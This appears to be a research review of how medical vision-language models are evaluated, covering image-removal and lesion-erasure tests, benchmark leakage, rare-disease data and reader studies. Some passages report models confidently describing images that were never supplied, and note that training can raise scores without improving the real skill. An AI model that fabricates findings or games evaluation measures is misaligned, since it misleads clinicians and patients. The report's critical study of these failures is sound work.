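RadGraph F1 is better suited to radiology. Software extracts the clinical terms from each report and the relations between them (such as a nodule and its location), then measures how many the two reports share. Wording affects the score less, but the measure still doesn't reflect how serious an omission is. If each statement in the example counts as one item, the first report shares three of its four items with the radiologist's report and scores 0.75. It would get the same score if it had left out a remark about heart size instead of the nodule.

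Sellergren and colleagues list a RadGraph F1 of 30.3 out of 100 for MedGemma after extra training on chest X-ray reports. This was the best published result at the time for models that write both the findings and the conclusion. Two good radiologists would also choose different details to report, so the score does not mean that 70% of the report was wrong. Without a score for a second radiologist, it is hard to tell how much the model could still improve.

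Google defends ROUGE-L for tissue slides by citing its earlier finding that the scores correlated well with pathologists' ratings. A correlation across many slides does not rule out high scores for some dangerous errors. Human expert evaluation is also uncommon. Mehmood and colleagues found it in four of 13 representative studies of medical vision-language models. None of the 13 reported RadGraph F1, although several did not involve writing reports.

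### Removing the image

A correct answer to a question about an image is weak evidence that a model can read images if it could have answered without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, first with the images and then without. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed needed the image and whose text gave no clues.

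*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on four models and six benchmarks. *PathoJev* (2026) ran the same check on two sizes of a pathology model. *MedProb* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal numbers of vision-language models, once with the real images and once with black ones.

| Questions | Model | Correct with image | Correct without image |
|---|---|---|---|
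| *JAMA* quiz | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM quiz | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| MedXpertQA image questions | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| MedXpertQA image questions | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | PathoJev, 27 billion weights | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | PathoJev, 9 billion weights | 94.6% | 62.1% |
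| SLAKE | Classifier on Llama 3.2 | 82.4% | 67.2% |
| VQA-RAD | Classifier on Llama 3.2 | 76.0% | 68.4% |

The two PathoJev models score equally well with images, but the larger model's score drops much less when the images are removed. The same benchmark can therefore test image reading fairly in one model and poorly in another.

Some of the accuracy without images is legitimate, because the journal quizzes include a patient's history, which a good doctor would also use to narrow down the diagnosis. But the history can't explain GPT-5's 37.7% on the 175 questions without textual clues, where guessing gives 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the same questions because it often refused to answer, which is the better response when an image is missing.

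Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images. This overstates how well the models can answer without images, because it includes lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions they used have yes or no answers, so a model that scored 75% with images would keep two-thirds of that score, on average, by guessing at random. On MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy, according to the counts in the same paper.

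When Asadi and colleagues asked the models about images they had never attached, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent images, it named diseases far more often than it gave a normal result, and melanoma was among the common answers. This is worrying because, if an upload failed in a clinic, the software might return a diagnosis instead of an error message.

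*ReXVQA* (2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. It reported that MedGemma scored 83.84% on a sample of 200 cases, while the best of three radiology residents scored 77.27%, and described this as AI exceeding expert human performance. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small language model, with 3 billion weights and no way to process images, on the benchmark's public questions and answers. On the private test questions, this model beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

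The text-only model had presumably learned patterns in how the questions were written, such as which kinds of options tend to be correct. MedGemma may not have used the same patterns, but its benchmark score can no longer support a claim that it reads X-rays better than a resident. ReXVQA's developers do not appear to have published a reply.

### Changing what the image shows

Removing the image from a question shows how well a model can answer without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it has one. To test that, Lotfinia and colleagues swapped the X-ray and kept the question the same. They gave 2,548 questions to eight systems, two of which were language models that received only the text.

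MedGemma 1.5 answered 58.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.3% for the text-only version of MedGemma. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question and scored 47.9%, slightly below the 52.0% it would have got by always answering no. In one group of questions, every finding was present, so always answering yes would have scored 100%; the text-only model scored 91.8%.

MedGemma 1.5 uses the X-ray more than these totals suggest. When the researchers swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the opposite answer was correct, the model changed 53.5% of its previously correct answers. It changed 23.9% when the new X-ray had the same correct answer. Its answers depend to some extent on the finding in the image, but nearly half of those that should have changed did not.

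Two of the three radiologists in the study read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

Gu and colleagues tried a similar swap on 40 NEJM questions, choosing new images that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign that models rely on learned links between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder. The result is also good evidence that GPT-5 was using the images. If it had given the same answers regardless of the image, it would have scored at most 16.7% after the swap, because all its previously correct answers would now be wrong.

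Swapping the image changes everything in it, including the patient's build and the position of any tubes. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change, using software to replace a marked lesion with plausible tissue in 219 colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone.

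Nine current commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased images. MedGemma 1.5 did so on 54.3%. When the researchers replaced the image with plain grey, none of the nine commercial models reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. The instructions offered that option, which probably helped. A developer who tested only with blank images would have concluded that these models use the image properly.

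The erasures were not perfect. Two specialists checked 36 of them without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 that the specialists accepted as free of the finding, the commercial models reported it 43.3% of the time (confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). On the other 16, they reported it 64.6% of the time. Some of the models' apparent errors were therefore probably correct readings of what was left of the lesion, but many were not.

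The wording of the question mattered here too. After a polyp was erased from an image, the commercial models still reported a polyp in 26.9% of cases when asked about one, and an abnormality in 52.4% when asked about any abnormality. Wording may explain only part of that difference, because the two questions were asked about different cases and an image can contain a second abnormality.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of this kind. It reported only 9.6% of erased lesions and still correctly answered 84.9% of the questions about images with lesions. But when tested on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy video frames, where one frame in each pair showed a polyp and the other did not, it was no better than the model they started from. At least for colonoscopy, training had improved the test score without improving the skill the test was meant to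 measure. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

### Test questions in the training data

A model's training data may also include the benchmark itself, since most medical benchmarks are public and developers train large models on huge collections of text and images from the web. If a model could answer 60% of a benchmark's questions without memorisation, but had memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it would score 68%.

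Sellergren and colleagues noticed that newer models tended to do better on older benchmarks. They think this reflects real progress but may also reflect leaked test data. For VQA-RAD, they replaced the original split between training and test questions to avoid overlap. Asadi and colleagues found that naming a benchmark in the prompt significantly raised the models' accuracy, which is a more direct sign that the models were already familiar with it.

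Besides memorising answers, a model may use the answer options as clues. Gu and colleagues took the 175 NEJM questions and replaced all four wrong options with answers from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing. If it had memorised the diagnosis for each question, it should still have recognised the right option. It may instead have used the original options as a clue, since exam writers usually choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. With the image, the same change made the questions easier, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%.

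Keeping the test questions secret prevents memorisation but doesn't remove patterns like these. The text-only model scored higher than the models it was compared with on ReXVQA's private questions because those questions resembled the public ones.

### Averages that hide a weak result

Google summarises MedGemma 1.5's image reading in one number, the average of seven scores. Four come from chest X-rays and one each from tissue, skin and eye images. A 20-point drop in the skin score would lower the average by less than three points.

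The average of the seven scores rose by about 2.6 points from MedGemma 1 to MedGemma 1.5. About two-thirds of that rise came from one test, diabetic retinopathy grading. The average excludes SLAKE and VQA-RAD, where the new model did worse, and including them would have reduced the gain to less than half a point. It also combines three different measures (accuracy, F1 and RadGraph F1), so a point on one isn't equivalent to a point on another.

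### Repairing the tests

The simplest fix is for benchmark developers to run the test without images before releasing it. *OpenMedReason* (2026) did this with five models, using blank images. Accuracy fell by roughly 25%, and scores for the quality of the models' reasoning fell by 30–51%. The images clearly affect performance on the benchmark, but a model can still get many answers right without them.

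Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter method called B-Clean. They run every model without images and remove any question that at least one model answers correctly. With three models, this left 514 of MedXpertQA's 2,000 image questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing.

A score that low suggests a side effect of the method. It removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck, as well as flawed ones, and keeps those whose text led every model to a wrong answer. The remaining set is therefore unusually hard, and Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, 2026) adds that cleaning up the text can fix only some of these errors, because others arise in how a model represents images.

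Testing at hospitals that supplied no training data addresses a different problem, which is that a model may be fitted to one hospital's patients, scanners and reporting style. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the largest test of this kind for chest X-ray reports, a leaderboard that applies eight measures to three public datasets and a collection of 10,000 studies.

*Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the leaderboard between 24 models, using 10,000 private studies from 67 American sites. On normal X-rays, 92% of the reports by the best model, MAIRA-2, had no significant errors. The best model on abnormal X-rays was MedVersa, at 43%, and its figure fell to 12% under a stricter standard that rejected reports with any error calling for action. If most of the X-rays in the set were normal,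 an average over all patients would mostly reflect performance on those.

MedVersa's rank also varied by site, from first at several to 17th or lower at three others. A hospital that chose the overall winner could therefore get one of the weaker models for its own patients.

The choice of measure changes the ranking too. On the private studies, a model called MoERad-IU had the best RadGraph score but came sixth on FineRadScore, which uses a language model to look for clinical errors. On the MIMIC-CXR studies, it came 21st on FineRadScore. This may be because it was trained on IU-Xray, another public collection, as its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues note that models generally did best on the dataset they had trained on.

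A public leaderboard also gives developers a target. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, from Microsoft, describes UniRG-CXR, which achieved the best overall result on ReXrank. Its developers found that ordinary fine-tuning tends to teach a model stock phrases, so they used reinforcement learning to improve its scores on the evaluation measures directly. They report that the gains carry over to other institutions. However, a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of any measure it trains on, so a fair comparison would need at least one measure that its developers had not used in training.

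## Why rarer specialties and diseases lack data

Report-writing leaderboards use chest X-rays largely because hospitals produce them in huge numbers, each examination is only one or two flat images, and a radiologist normally writes a report on it. The report supplies both training text and labels, so nobody has to label the images separately. Few other fields have all of these advantages.

### What keeps other images scarce

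Doctors in some specialties take fewer pictures. A dermatologist can often diagnose a rash by sight, without photographing it. If there is a photograph, any description of it is usually in the visit notes, along with the history and treatment plan. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedPMC* that the text accompanying clinical images is often only a diagnostic label or a short report, with no detailed description of what the image shows.

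Video is also hard to label. Suppose an endoscopy lasts 20 minutes at 30 frames per second, and the report mentions one polyp that was in view for five seconds. Only 150 of the 36,000 frames show the polyp, and someone has to find them before a developer can use the report as a label. Many hospitals also keep only a few still pictures instead of the full video.

Privacy rules affect all medical images, but head scans are especially hard to share because they include the patient's face, so removing the name isn't enough. Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, give this as the reason brain scans are underrepresented in public data.

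Rare diseases also have few experts who can label the images. The image alone is often not enough to confirm the diagnosis, so someone has to link it to a biopsy or genetic test result, which may be in another department's records.

*Project Imaging-X* (2026), a survey of open medical imaging datasets, found 502 collections of 2D images. Among those with labels, tissue images and X-rays dominate, followed by CT, MRI and retinal photographs. The retina, breast and brain have large shares, which the survey links to established screening, though this explains the retina and breast better than the brain. The uterus, heart, oesophagus and limb joints have much smaller shares. Hospitals often X-ray knees and wrists, so joint images are probably scarce because they have not been collected and released.

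Even large collections often come from a single place.

| Images | Number | Source of the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays added for MedGemma 1.5 | 605,732 | One Indian hospital system |
| CT and MRI of the head and neck (Kondepudi and colleagues) | 566,915 studies | University of Michigan hospitals |
| Chest CT with reports (CT-RATE) | 25,692 scans | One centre |
| Skin photographs of hospital patients (Kim and colleagues) | 10,524 | Yale New Haven Health System |

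A model trained on a dataset from one region is exposed only to the diseases, scanners and skin tones in that dataset. Adding more patients from the same hospitals does little to broaden that range.

Erdman, Heller and colleagues reviewed 180 public datasets in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025) and found that children account for less than 1% of the data. Doctors scan children less often than adults, partly to limit radiation, but that is unlikely to explain such a small share. Data is therefore especially scarce for diseases that occur mainly in children, because the datasets include few children and the diseases are rare in adults.

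### Why testing needs more patients than training

Developers can get more out of a small training set by pretraining on unlabelled images, showing the network the same rare case many times or using data from related diseases. For a test, they need new patients with a confirmed diagnosis, because repeated tests on one patient still count as one case.

Suppose a condition appears in 1 of every 2,000 scans. A test set of 100,000 scans, larger than most in medical AI, would hold about 50 cases. If the model catches 45 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

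Margin = 1.96 × √( s × (1 − s) / n )

Here s is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of diseased patients, not the number of scans. With s at 0.9 and n at 50, the margin is 8.3 percentage points either way. The 99,950 scans without the condition determine specificity to within about 0.2 points, but they don't help measure sensitivity. Even a test on 100,000 scans can therefore leave open whether the model misses one case in five or one in twenty.

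A model that misses no cases in a test may still miss some in practice. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no misses in 50 cases, the model could still be missing up to about 6% of patients with the disease. The table uses the exact formula because the rule slightly overstates this upper limit for very small samples.

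| Diseased patients in the test | Margin if sensitivity is 90% | Miss rate still possible after zero misses | Scans needed at 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 points | 26% | 20,000 |
| 50 | 8 points | 6% | 100,000 |
| 100 | 6 points | 3% | 200,000 |
| 400 | 3 points | 0.7% | 800,000 |

Estimates for subgroups of patients are even less certain. If five of the 50 patients are children and the model detects the disease in all five, it could still miss 45% of affected children overall.

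Even the Michigan collection, which covers about two decades of care, would contain only about 283 cases of a condition found in 1 of 2,000 studies. Using all of them for testing would give a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points and leave none for training.

Researchers can avoid screening 800,000 scans by gathering known cases from many hospitals, which is usually the only practical way to measure sensitivity for a rare disease. But the cases that hospital staff remember and submit may be more typical or more severe than those seen in daily use. A set of only diseased patients also can't be used to measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when nearly every patient is healthy.

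### Rare-disease tests from 2026

Two recent tests use this approach. *GAZE* (2026) describes a system tested on NOVA, a benchmark of 906 brain MRI cases covering 281 rare conditions. The system lets a medical vision-language model re-examine an image by zooming in or changing the contrast, and search for medical articles and similar images. Its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 34.9% of cases. It scored 58.2 out of 100 for locating lesions on a fairly lenient measure that accepts any box with an overlap score of at least 0.3.

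NOVA has 906 cases, so a model's overall accuracy is uncertain by only about three percentage points. However, the benchmark averages just over three cases per condition. A model that correctly diagnosed all three patients with one disease could still be wrong in up to 63% of such patients. NOVA can therefore rank models on rare brain disease in general, but it can't establish that a model is reliable for a particular disease.

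Depending on the model, searching the literature could improve the diagnosis but make the lesion's location less accurate. A doctor who saw only the diagnostic score might think the search had improved both.

*MMRareBench* (2026) has 1,756 questions about diagnosis, treatment, which examination to order next and how findings in different images fit together. They come with 7,958 images from published case reports, or about 4.5 per question. The results suggest that medical fine-tuning can narrow the gap in diagnosis but may weaken a model's ability to combine several images. For rare diseases, that loss would outweigh the gain, because a doctor with little experience of the condition has to rely on all the evidence in the case.

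### Training on a hospital's whole archive

Most public datasets contain scans selected for one disease. Kondepudi and colleagues instead took nearly everything in the University of Michigan's archive of head and neck scans up to June 2023. After removing damaged and non-image files, they had 5.24 million 3D volumes, which they used to train an encoder called NeuroVFM. It covers only one part of the body, so it isn't a generalist model in the medical sense, but the method could work for other parts.

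The software cuts each scan into cubes 16 mm wide and hides about 85% of them. A student network processes the visible cubes, and a second small network, the predictor, uses the result to predict a list of numbers for each hidden cube. A teacher network, which is a running average of the student as in MerMED-FM, processes the whole scan to supply the correct lists. Training lowers this loss:

Loss = Σk d( p(k), t(k) )

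Here p(k) is the predicted list for hidden cube k, t(k) is the teacher's list for the same cube, and d measures how far apart the two lists are. A large tumour pushes neighbouring structures aside, so the visible cubes often contain clues to what is hidden. The method needs no labels or reports, so the team could include about 122,000 studies for which they had found no report. A full training run took less than 1,000 hours of graphics-processor time, which a university can afford.

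The team ran the main test on every head or neck scan from the following year, more than 21,000 CT and 29,000 MRI studies. They froze the encoder and trained small classifiers on labels that GPT-4.1-mini had extracted from reports. The average AUROC was 0.927 over 82 diagnoses on CT and 0.925 over 74 on MRI. NeuroVFM beat DINOv3, which was trained on 1.7 billion everyday images, and BiomedCLIP, which was trained on figures from articles. Those two models process 2D slices, so part of NeuroVFM's lead may come from its 3D input. It also beat a 3D model that the team trained on scans and reports from the same archive, and two other image-only methods trained on that archive, so the training method evidently mattered as well as the data.

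An archive helps with moderately rare diseases partly because labelled cases from one kind of scan can make up for missing cases in another. Kondepudi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on CT for certain conditions, such as Chiari malformation (in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal), also worked on MRI without further training. For the seven diagnoses they tested, the AUROC stayed within 0.05 of that of a classifier trained on the kind of scan being tested. An archive can also reduce the number of labels needed. AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026), which covers the version published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that NeuroVFM matched competing models on some rare conditions with less than half as many labelled examples.

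Common diseases keep their advantage, though, because the F1 score rose by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in positive training cases, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 30 cases to 300 helped about as much as going from 300 to 3,000. The analysis left out diagnoses with fewer than 30 positive cases for training and 10 for testing. A disease with a prevalence of 1 in 2,000 would have only about 10 CT cases and 15 MRI cases in the test year, so the analysis provides little evidence on diseases rarer than that, which is about where the rare-disease problem becomes severe.

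The team also connected NeuroVFM to an open language model to write findings. They trained it on 444,188 examples drawn from about 270,000 different studies, sampling those with rare diagnoses more often. Performance improved, but the extra examples were repeats of the same patients. On 300 selected studies, about 10% of the key findings in its reports were wrong, compared with about 20% for GPT-5. Three experts, all members of the research team, preferred NeuroVFM's reports by more than two to one without knowing which model had written which. GPT-5 cannot take in whole volumes, so it received shrunken images and only every other slice. Newer general-purpose models have since overtaken GPT-5.

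In a week-long trial on more than 1,100 new scans, the system sorted urgent from non-urgent cases with 92.6% accuracy, against 71.2% for a system based on GPT-5, according to AZoLifeSciences. But it missed the critical finding in its reports on 21 of the 155 patients who had one. That is a sensitivity of 86.5%, plus or minus about five points, for all critical findings combined. The trial was far too short to measure performance on any uncommon finding.

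Other hospitals can download NeuroVFM's weights for non-commercial use, but not the scans used to train it. The model did well on most of the public datasets the team tried, although BiomedCLIP was better at estimating age from a brain MRI. Within the Michigan system, its MRI scores were lower at one of the three main sites. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2026) describes a similar model, Prima, trained on more than 220,000 MRI studies from a large academic health system. Both projects depend on a large, well-organised digital archive, which hospitals in poorer regions are the least likely to have, and even a large archive has few scans of diseases its hospital rarely sees.

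### Mining published articles

Medical journals have the opposite bias because doctors publish unusual cases. A disease that one hospital sees once a decade may have dozens of published pictures. PubMed Central, a free online archive, holds millions of journal articles, but most of their figures are charts or several pictures combined under one caption.

To build MedPMC, Kim and colleagues started with 6.1 million articles and set aside about a million whose licences were unclear or barred sharing altered copies. Before downloading any images, they ran a text classifier on the captions and the sentences that mention each figure, which picked out 3.7 million likely medical figures. Of these, 3.1 million had several panels. Other neural networks split them into 29 million separate panels, matched each panel to its part of the caption and discarded figures where the numbers of panels and caption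 parts differed. A final classifier removed the remaining charts and diagrams.

The resulting dataset has about 11 million image–text pairs. These include 3.1 million whole figures and 7.3 million panels cut from such figures, so there are fewer distinct images than pairs. Human reviewers judged 95.3% of a sample to be medical, compared with 19.7% for BIOMEDICA, an earlier collection from the same archive. Splitting captions is the least accurate step, with an F1 score of 81.4 out of 100, so some panels have the wrong text.

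The collection's mix of images is quite different from a hospital's. Among its radiology images, 31.7% are MRI, 23.4% are CT and only 15.1% are X-rays. It also includes PET, angiography, endoscopy and surgical photographs, which are hard to find elsewhere in large numbers.

To test the data, Kim and colleagues trained an encoder, MedPMC-CLIP, with the same design and settings as BMC-CLIP, which had trained on BIOMEDICA's 24 million pairs. MedPMC-CLIP's average zero-shot AUROC across 26 benchmarks was 7.1 points higher out of 100, and it did better in 10 of 11 specialties. The team stresses that MedPMC-CLIP trained on fewer than half as many pairs. But if only about a fifth of BIOMEDICA is medical, MedPMC-CLIP trained on more medical pairs, about ten million compared with roughly five million for BMC-CLIP. The gain may come as much from having more medical images as from matching them with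 text more carefully.

The encoder also improved a vision-language model, mainly on simpler questions. On OmniMedVQA, accuracy rose by 28.3 points for recognising the modality and by 11.1 points, to only 45.4%, for diagnosis and grading. On the harder MMMU questions, the gain was 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from −4.1 to 8.0.

Given a written description of a skin finding, MedPMC-CLIP outscored BMC-CLIP by 11.7 points at placing matching photographs of real Yale patients among its first five results. The team also used a separate encoder to find the public image most similar to each Yale photograph. That image came from MedPMC 51.5% of the time, even though three dedicated skin datasets had each contributed a sample of the same size.

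Images from published articles can't replace routine clinical images. Authors choose clear, striking examples, and a caption may state a diagnosis that came from a blood test and isn't visible in the image. A CT scan usually appears as one or two chosen slices rather than a whole volume. The articles also don't show how common a disease is among the patients a hospital scans.

Benchmarks often take their test questions from the same articles. *MMRareBench* takes its images from case reports in PubMed Central, so a model trained on MedPMC may already have learned from some of those images and their captions. Kim and colleagues excluded four COVID-19 datasets from one of their tests for this reason. For a very rare disease, the published cases may be nearly all that are available, and developers can't use the same cases for both training and testing.

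### Generating synthetic images

When real images are scarce, a generative model can produce synthetic ones. MINIM, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, was trained on OCT, retinal photographs, chest X-rays and chest CT, each paired with a description, and generates new images from text prompts. Clinicians scored its images from 1 to 3 for quality and agreement with the prompt, and its developers used the scores as a reward in further training, as they explain in *Generating synthetic medical data improves clinical applications*. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Image Generation* (Chen and Ng, 2025) reports that 91% of MINIM's OCT images received the top score after this step.

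Adding synthetic images to the training data improved several classifiers:

| Task | Real images only | With synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from chest CT | 58% | 79% |
| *EGFR* mutation type in lung cancer, from CT | 81.5% | 91.2% with equal numbers, 95.4% with five synthetic images per real one |
| HER2 status in breast cancer, from MRI | 79.2% | 94.0% with ten synthetic images per real one |

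Chen and Ng also report better diagnosis of retinal vasculitis, an uncommon inflammation of blood vessels in the eye, after clinicians selected which synthetic images to use. This selection took expert time, but probably much less than finding new patients would have.

These gains are large but need careful interpretation. A generator can combine what it learned from different images, and its output can balance a training set in which one disease hardly appears, but it has no other information about the disease. If the few real cases happen to come from older patients, the generator may produce images of the disease only in older lungs, and a classifier trained on a thousand of them will associate the disease with older lungs even more strongly.

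Clinicians can catch an OCT image that looks wrong, but they can't tell by looking whether a synthetic CT scan labelled with an *EGFR* mutation has the right label. Doctors normally identify the mutation by testing the tumour's DNA, and a synthetic patient has no tumour to test. The label is correct only if the generator has learned the true link between the mutation and the image. Chen and Ng list overfitting and weaker agreement between image and text for long prompts among MINIM's remaining problems, and they call for tests on new patients in varied settings.

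Synthetic images add no patients to a test set. If researchers have 20 real cases and generate 200 more, the sample size for calculating the margin of error is still 20. A high score on the 200 generated cases would mostly measure how well the classifier agrees with the generator.

### Fine-tuning on small samples

A pretrained model may need few labelled images for a new task. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning MerMED-FM on 10%, 30% and 50% of the available training data. When they used half the data instead of all of it, the average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.926 and specificity fell from 93.5% to 91.1%.

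How the models compare with less data depends on the kind of image. On CT, MerMED-FM beat BiomedCLIP and DINO at every data level. On eye images, it beat the specialist RETFound with a tenth of the data, but RETFound averaged higher on public retinal photographs when both models had all the data. On chest X-rays, it matched or beat the other models on AUROC but trailed RadDINO on F1. It also led on ultrasound with a tenth of the data, but stayed behind UNI on tissue images and PanDerm on skin images.

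This is decent evidence that a hospital could label fewer images for a common condition, but weaker evidence for rare diseases, because a tenth of a large dataset can still be a lot of images. HAM10000, one of the skin datasets, has about 10,000 photographs, so a tenth is about 1,000. The team also needed labelled validation images to choose the best version of the model after each of 50 rounds of training.

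Averages like these can hide low scores on individual diseases, such as MerMED-FM's on focal nodular hyperplasia. Balanced sampling gave each modality an equal share of MerMED-FM's pretraining but couldn't guarantee enough examples of each disease. DINO's result on the same lesion was even less stable, with a confidence interval from 0.655 to 0.999 over five training runs.

Fine-tuning also uses cases that are needed for testing. A hospital with 40 confirmed cases of a rare condition might train on 30 and test on 10. If the model caught all 10, it could still be missing up to 26% of patients with the condition. The hospital could instead rotate the groups, training a new version of the model each time, until every case has been used once for testing. If all 40 were caught, the upper limit on missed cases would fall to about 7%, but only for patients like those the hospital sees.

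## What has been shown with clinicians and what regulators have approved

Testing a model on confirmed cases, even a large set of them, does not show what doctors do with its output. The main reader studies of generalist models deal with chest X-ray reports, and the foundation-model products that have recently come before the FDA also have narrow uses.

### How radiologists rated MedVersa and MedGemma

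In the MedVersa paper in *NEJM AI*, radiologists judged the model's chest X-ray reports comparable to human-written ones in 64% of all cases and 91% of normal ones. *A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation* (Zhou, Adithan and colleagues, 2024), a revised preprint of the same work, had given higher figures of 71% and 95%. The result for abnormal X-rays matters most, but estimating it from the journal's figures depends on how many of the X-rays were normal. It would be 37% if half were normal and 55% if a quarter were.

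Sellergren and colleagues had experts compare MedGemma's reports with the original ones from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston hospital collection. The experts rated 68% of the reports on normal X-rays and 49% of those on abnormal X-rays as equal or superior to the original. They expected 81% of all the reports to lead to the same or better clinical decisions, which leaves 19% that could lead to worse ones. The equivalent of the 81% for Med-Gemini, a larger Google model, was 73%. MedGemma's 81% is higher than its ratings against the original reports because a report can be worse than the original without affecting treatment, for example if it leaves out an old, healed fracture.

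"Equal or superior" is a generous measure because it counts every tie in the model's favour. Suppose two equally good radiologists describe the same X-rays, and the raters call 40% of the pairs a tie. Each radiologist then wins 30% of the time and is "equal or superior" in 70% of cases. MedGemma's 68% on normal X-rays could therefore mean it is about as good as the original radiologists. On abnormal X-rays, the original report was better 51% of the time, so MedGemma won at most 49% of the time, and less if there were any ties. MedGemma had also trained on other reports from the same hospital, which probably helped it match the style of the original reports.

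Sellergren and colleagues also asked three physicians to rate each of MedGemma's answers to open-ended medical questions. The physicians marked 15.4% of the smaller model's answers as inaccurate, against 18.5% for Gemma 3. These were text questions, so the ratings reflect medical knowledge, not image reading, and provide no evidence of how well MedGemma or MedVersa reads dermatology or pathology images.

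### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

A study from Seoul National University Hospital is more informative because the raters also graded the human reports. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, used X-rays from 478 adults who came to the emergency department with a fever or breathing problems and had a chest CT on the same day. Five models wrote a report on each X-ray without seeing the patient's history. Three chest radiologists then rated these reports and the hospital's original in random order, without being told the source, giving 1,434 ratings for each source.

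| Share of ratings | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MedVersa | MAIRA-2 | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable miss that matters clinically | 13.9% | 5.3% | 16.8% | 25.9% | 24.5% | 43.0% |
| Usable as written or after minor edits | 74.3% | 84.5% | 71.4% | 63.7% | 65.6% | 41.1% |
| Contains invented information | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 12.3% | 17.4% | 11.0% |
| Clear language | 78.1% | 82.9% | 69.7% | 88.4% | 78.4% | 88.0% |
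| Median length in words | 5 | 10 | 275 | 46 | 19 | 32 |

MedGemma had slightly more unacceptable misses than the radiologists, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers also counted understandable misses (27.9% for MedGemma and 30.3% for the radiologists). MedVersa had nearly twice as many unacceptable misses as the radiologists, yet the raters found its language clearer.

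"Invented information" means anything that a single frontal X-ray can't show, such as a comparison with an earlier image. In one case, MedVersa added a statement about communicating with a physician. MedGemma's reports had a different problem, which was unnecessary detail. For a patient with a large collapsed lung, it listed a tumour, infection and fluid as possible explanations for what was obviously compressed lung tissue. A doctor in a busy emergency department would have to pick the useful part out of about 275 words.

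MedVersa's developers had earlier compared it with radiologists on a set of Stanford X-rays. Its average F1 score for chest findings was 0.734, against 0.610 for the radiologists. The Seoul results suggest that a higher score of this kind doesn't necessarily mean a model writes better reports than a radiologist.

The study has some weaknesses. The authors' affiliations include Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, the model that came out best. The raters could probably guess the source of many reports, since the radiologists typically wrote five words and MedGemma wrote hundreds. Residents wrote most of the hospital's reports until February 2024, so trainees wrote part of the human baseline. The patients were also sicker than average. All of them had a CT scan on the same day as their X-ray, and the X-ray was normal for only a third of them.

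### Time saved, in tests and in practice

In the revised MedVersa preprint, radiologists wrote reports faster and with fewer discrepancies when they used the model. Studies of narrower drafting systems provide more detailed evidence on speed.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study, separated the effect of having a draft from the quality of any particular model. Researchers used GPT-4 to produce simulated drafts and planted one to three errors in half of them. Three radiologists edited either a draft or a standard template. The drafts cut the average time from 573 to 435 seconds (24%), with no statistically significant difference in clinically significant errors. This is encouraging, but a study with three readers could easily miss a modest increase in errors.

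A reader study with a real model found a larger reduction in reading time. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without AI drafts, and the drafts cut their average time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Their sensitivity for some findings also rose.

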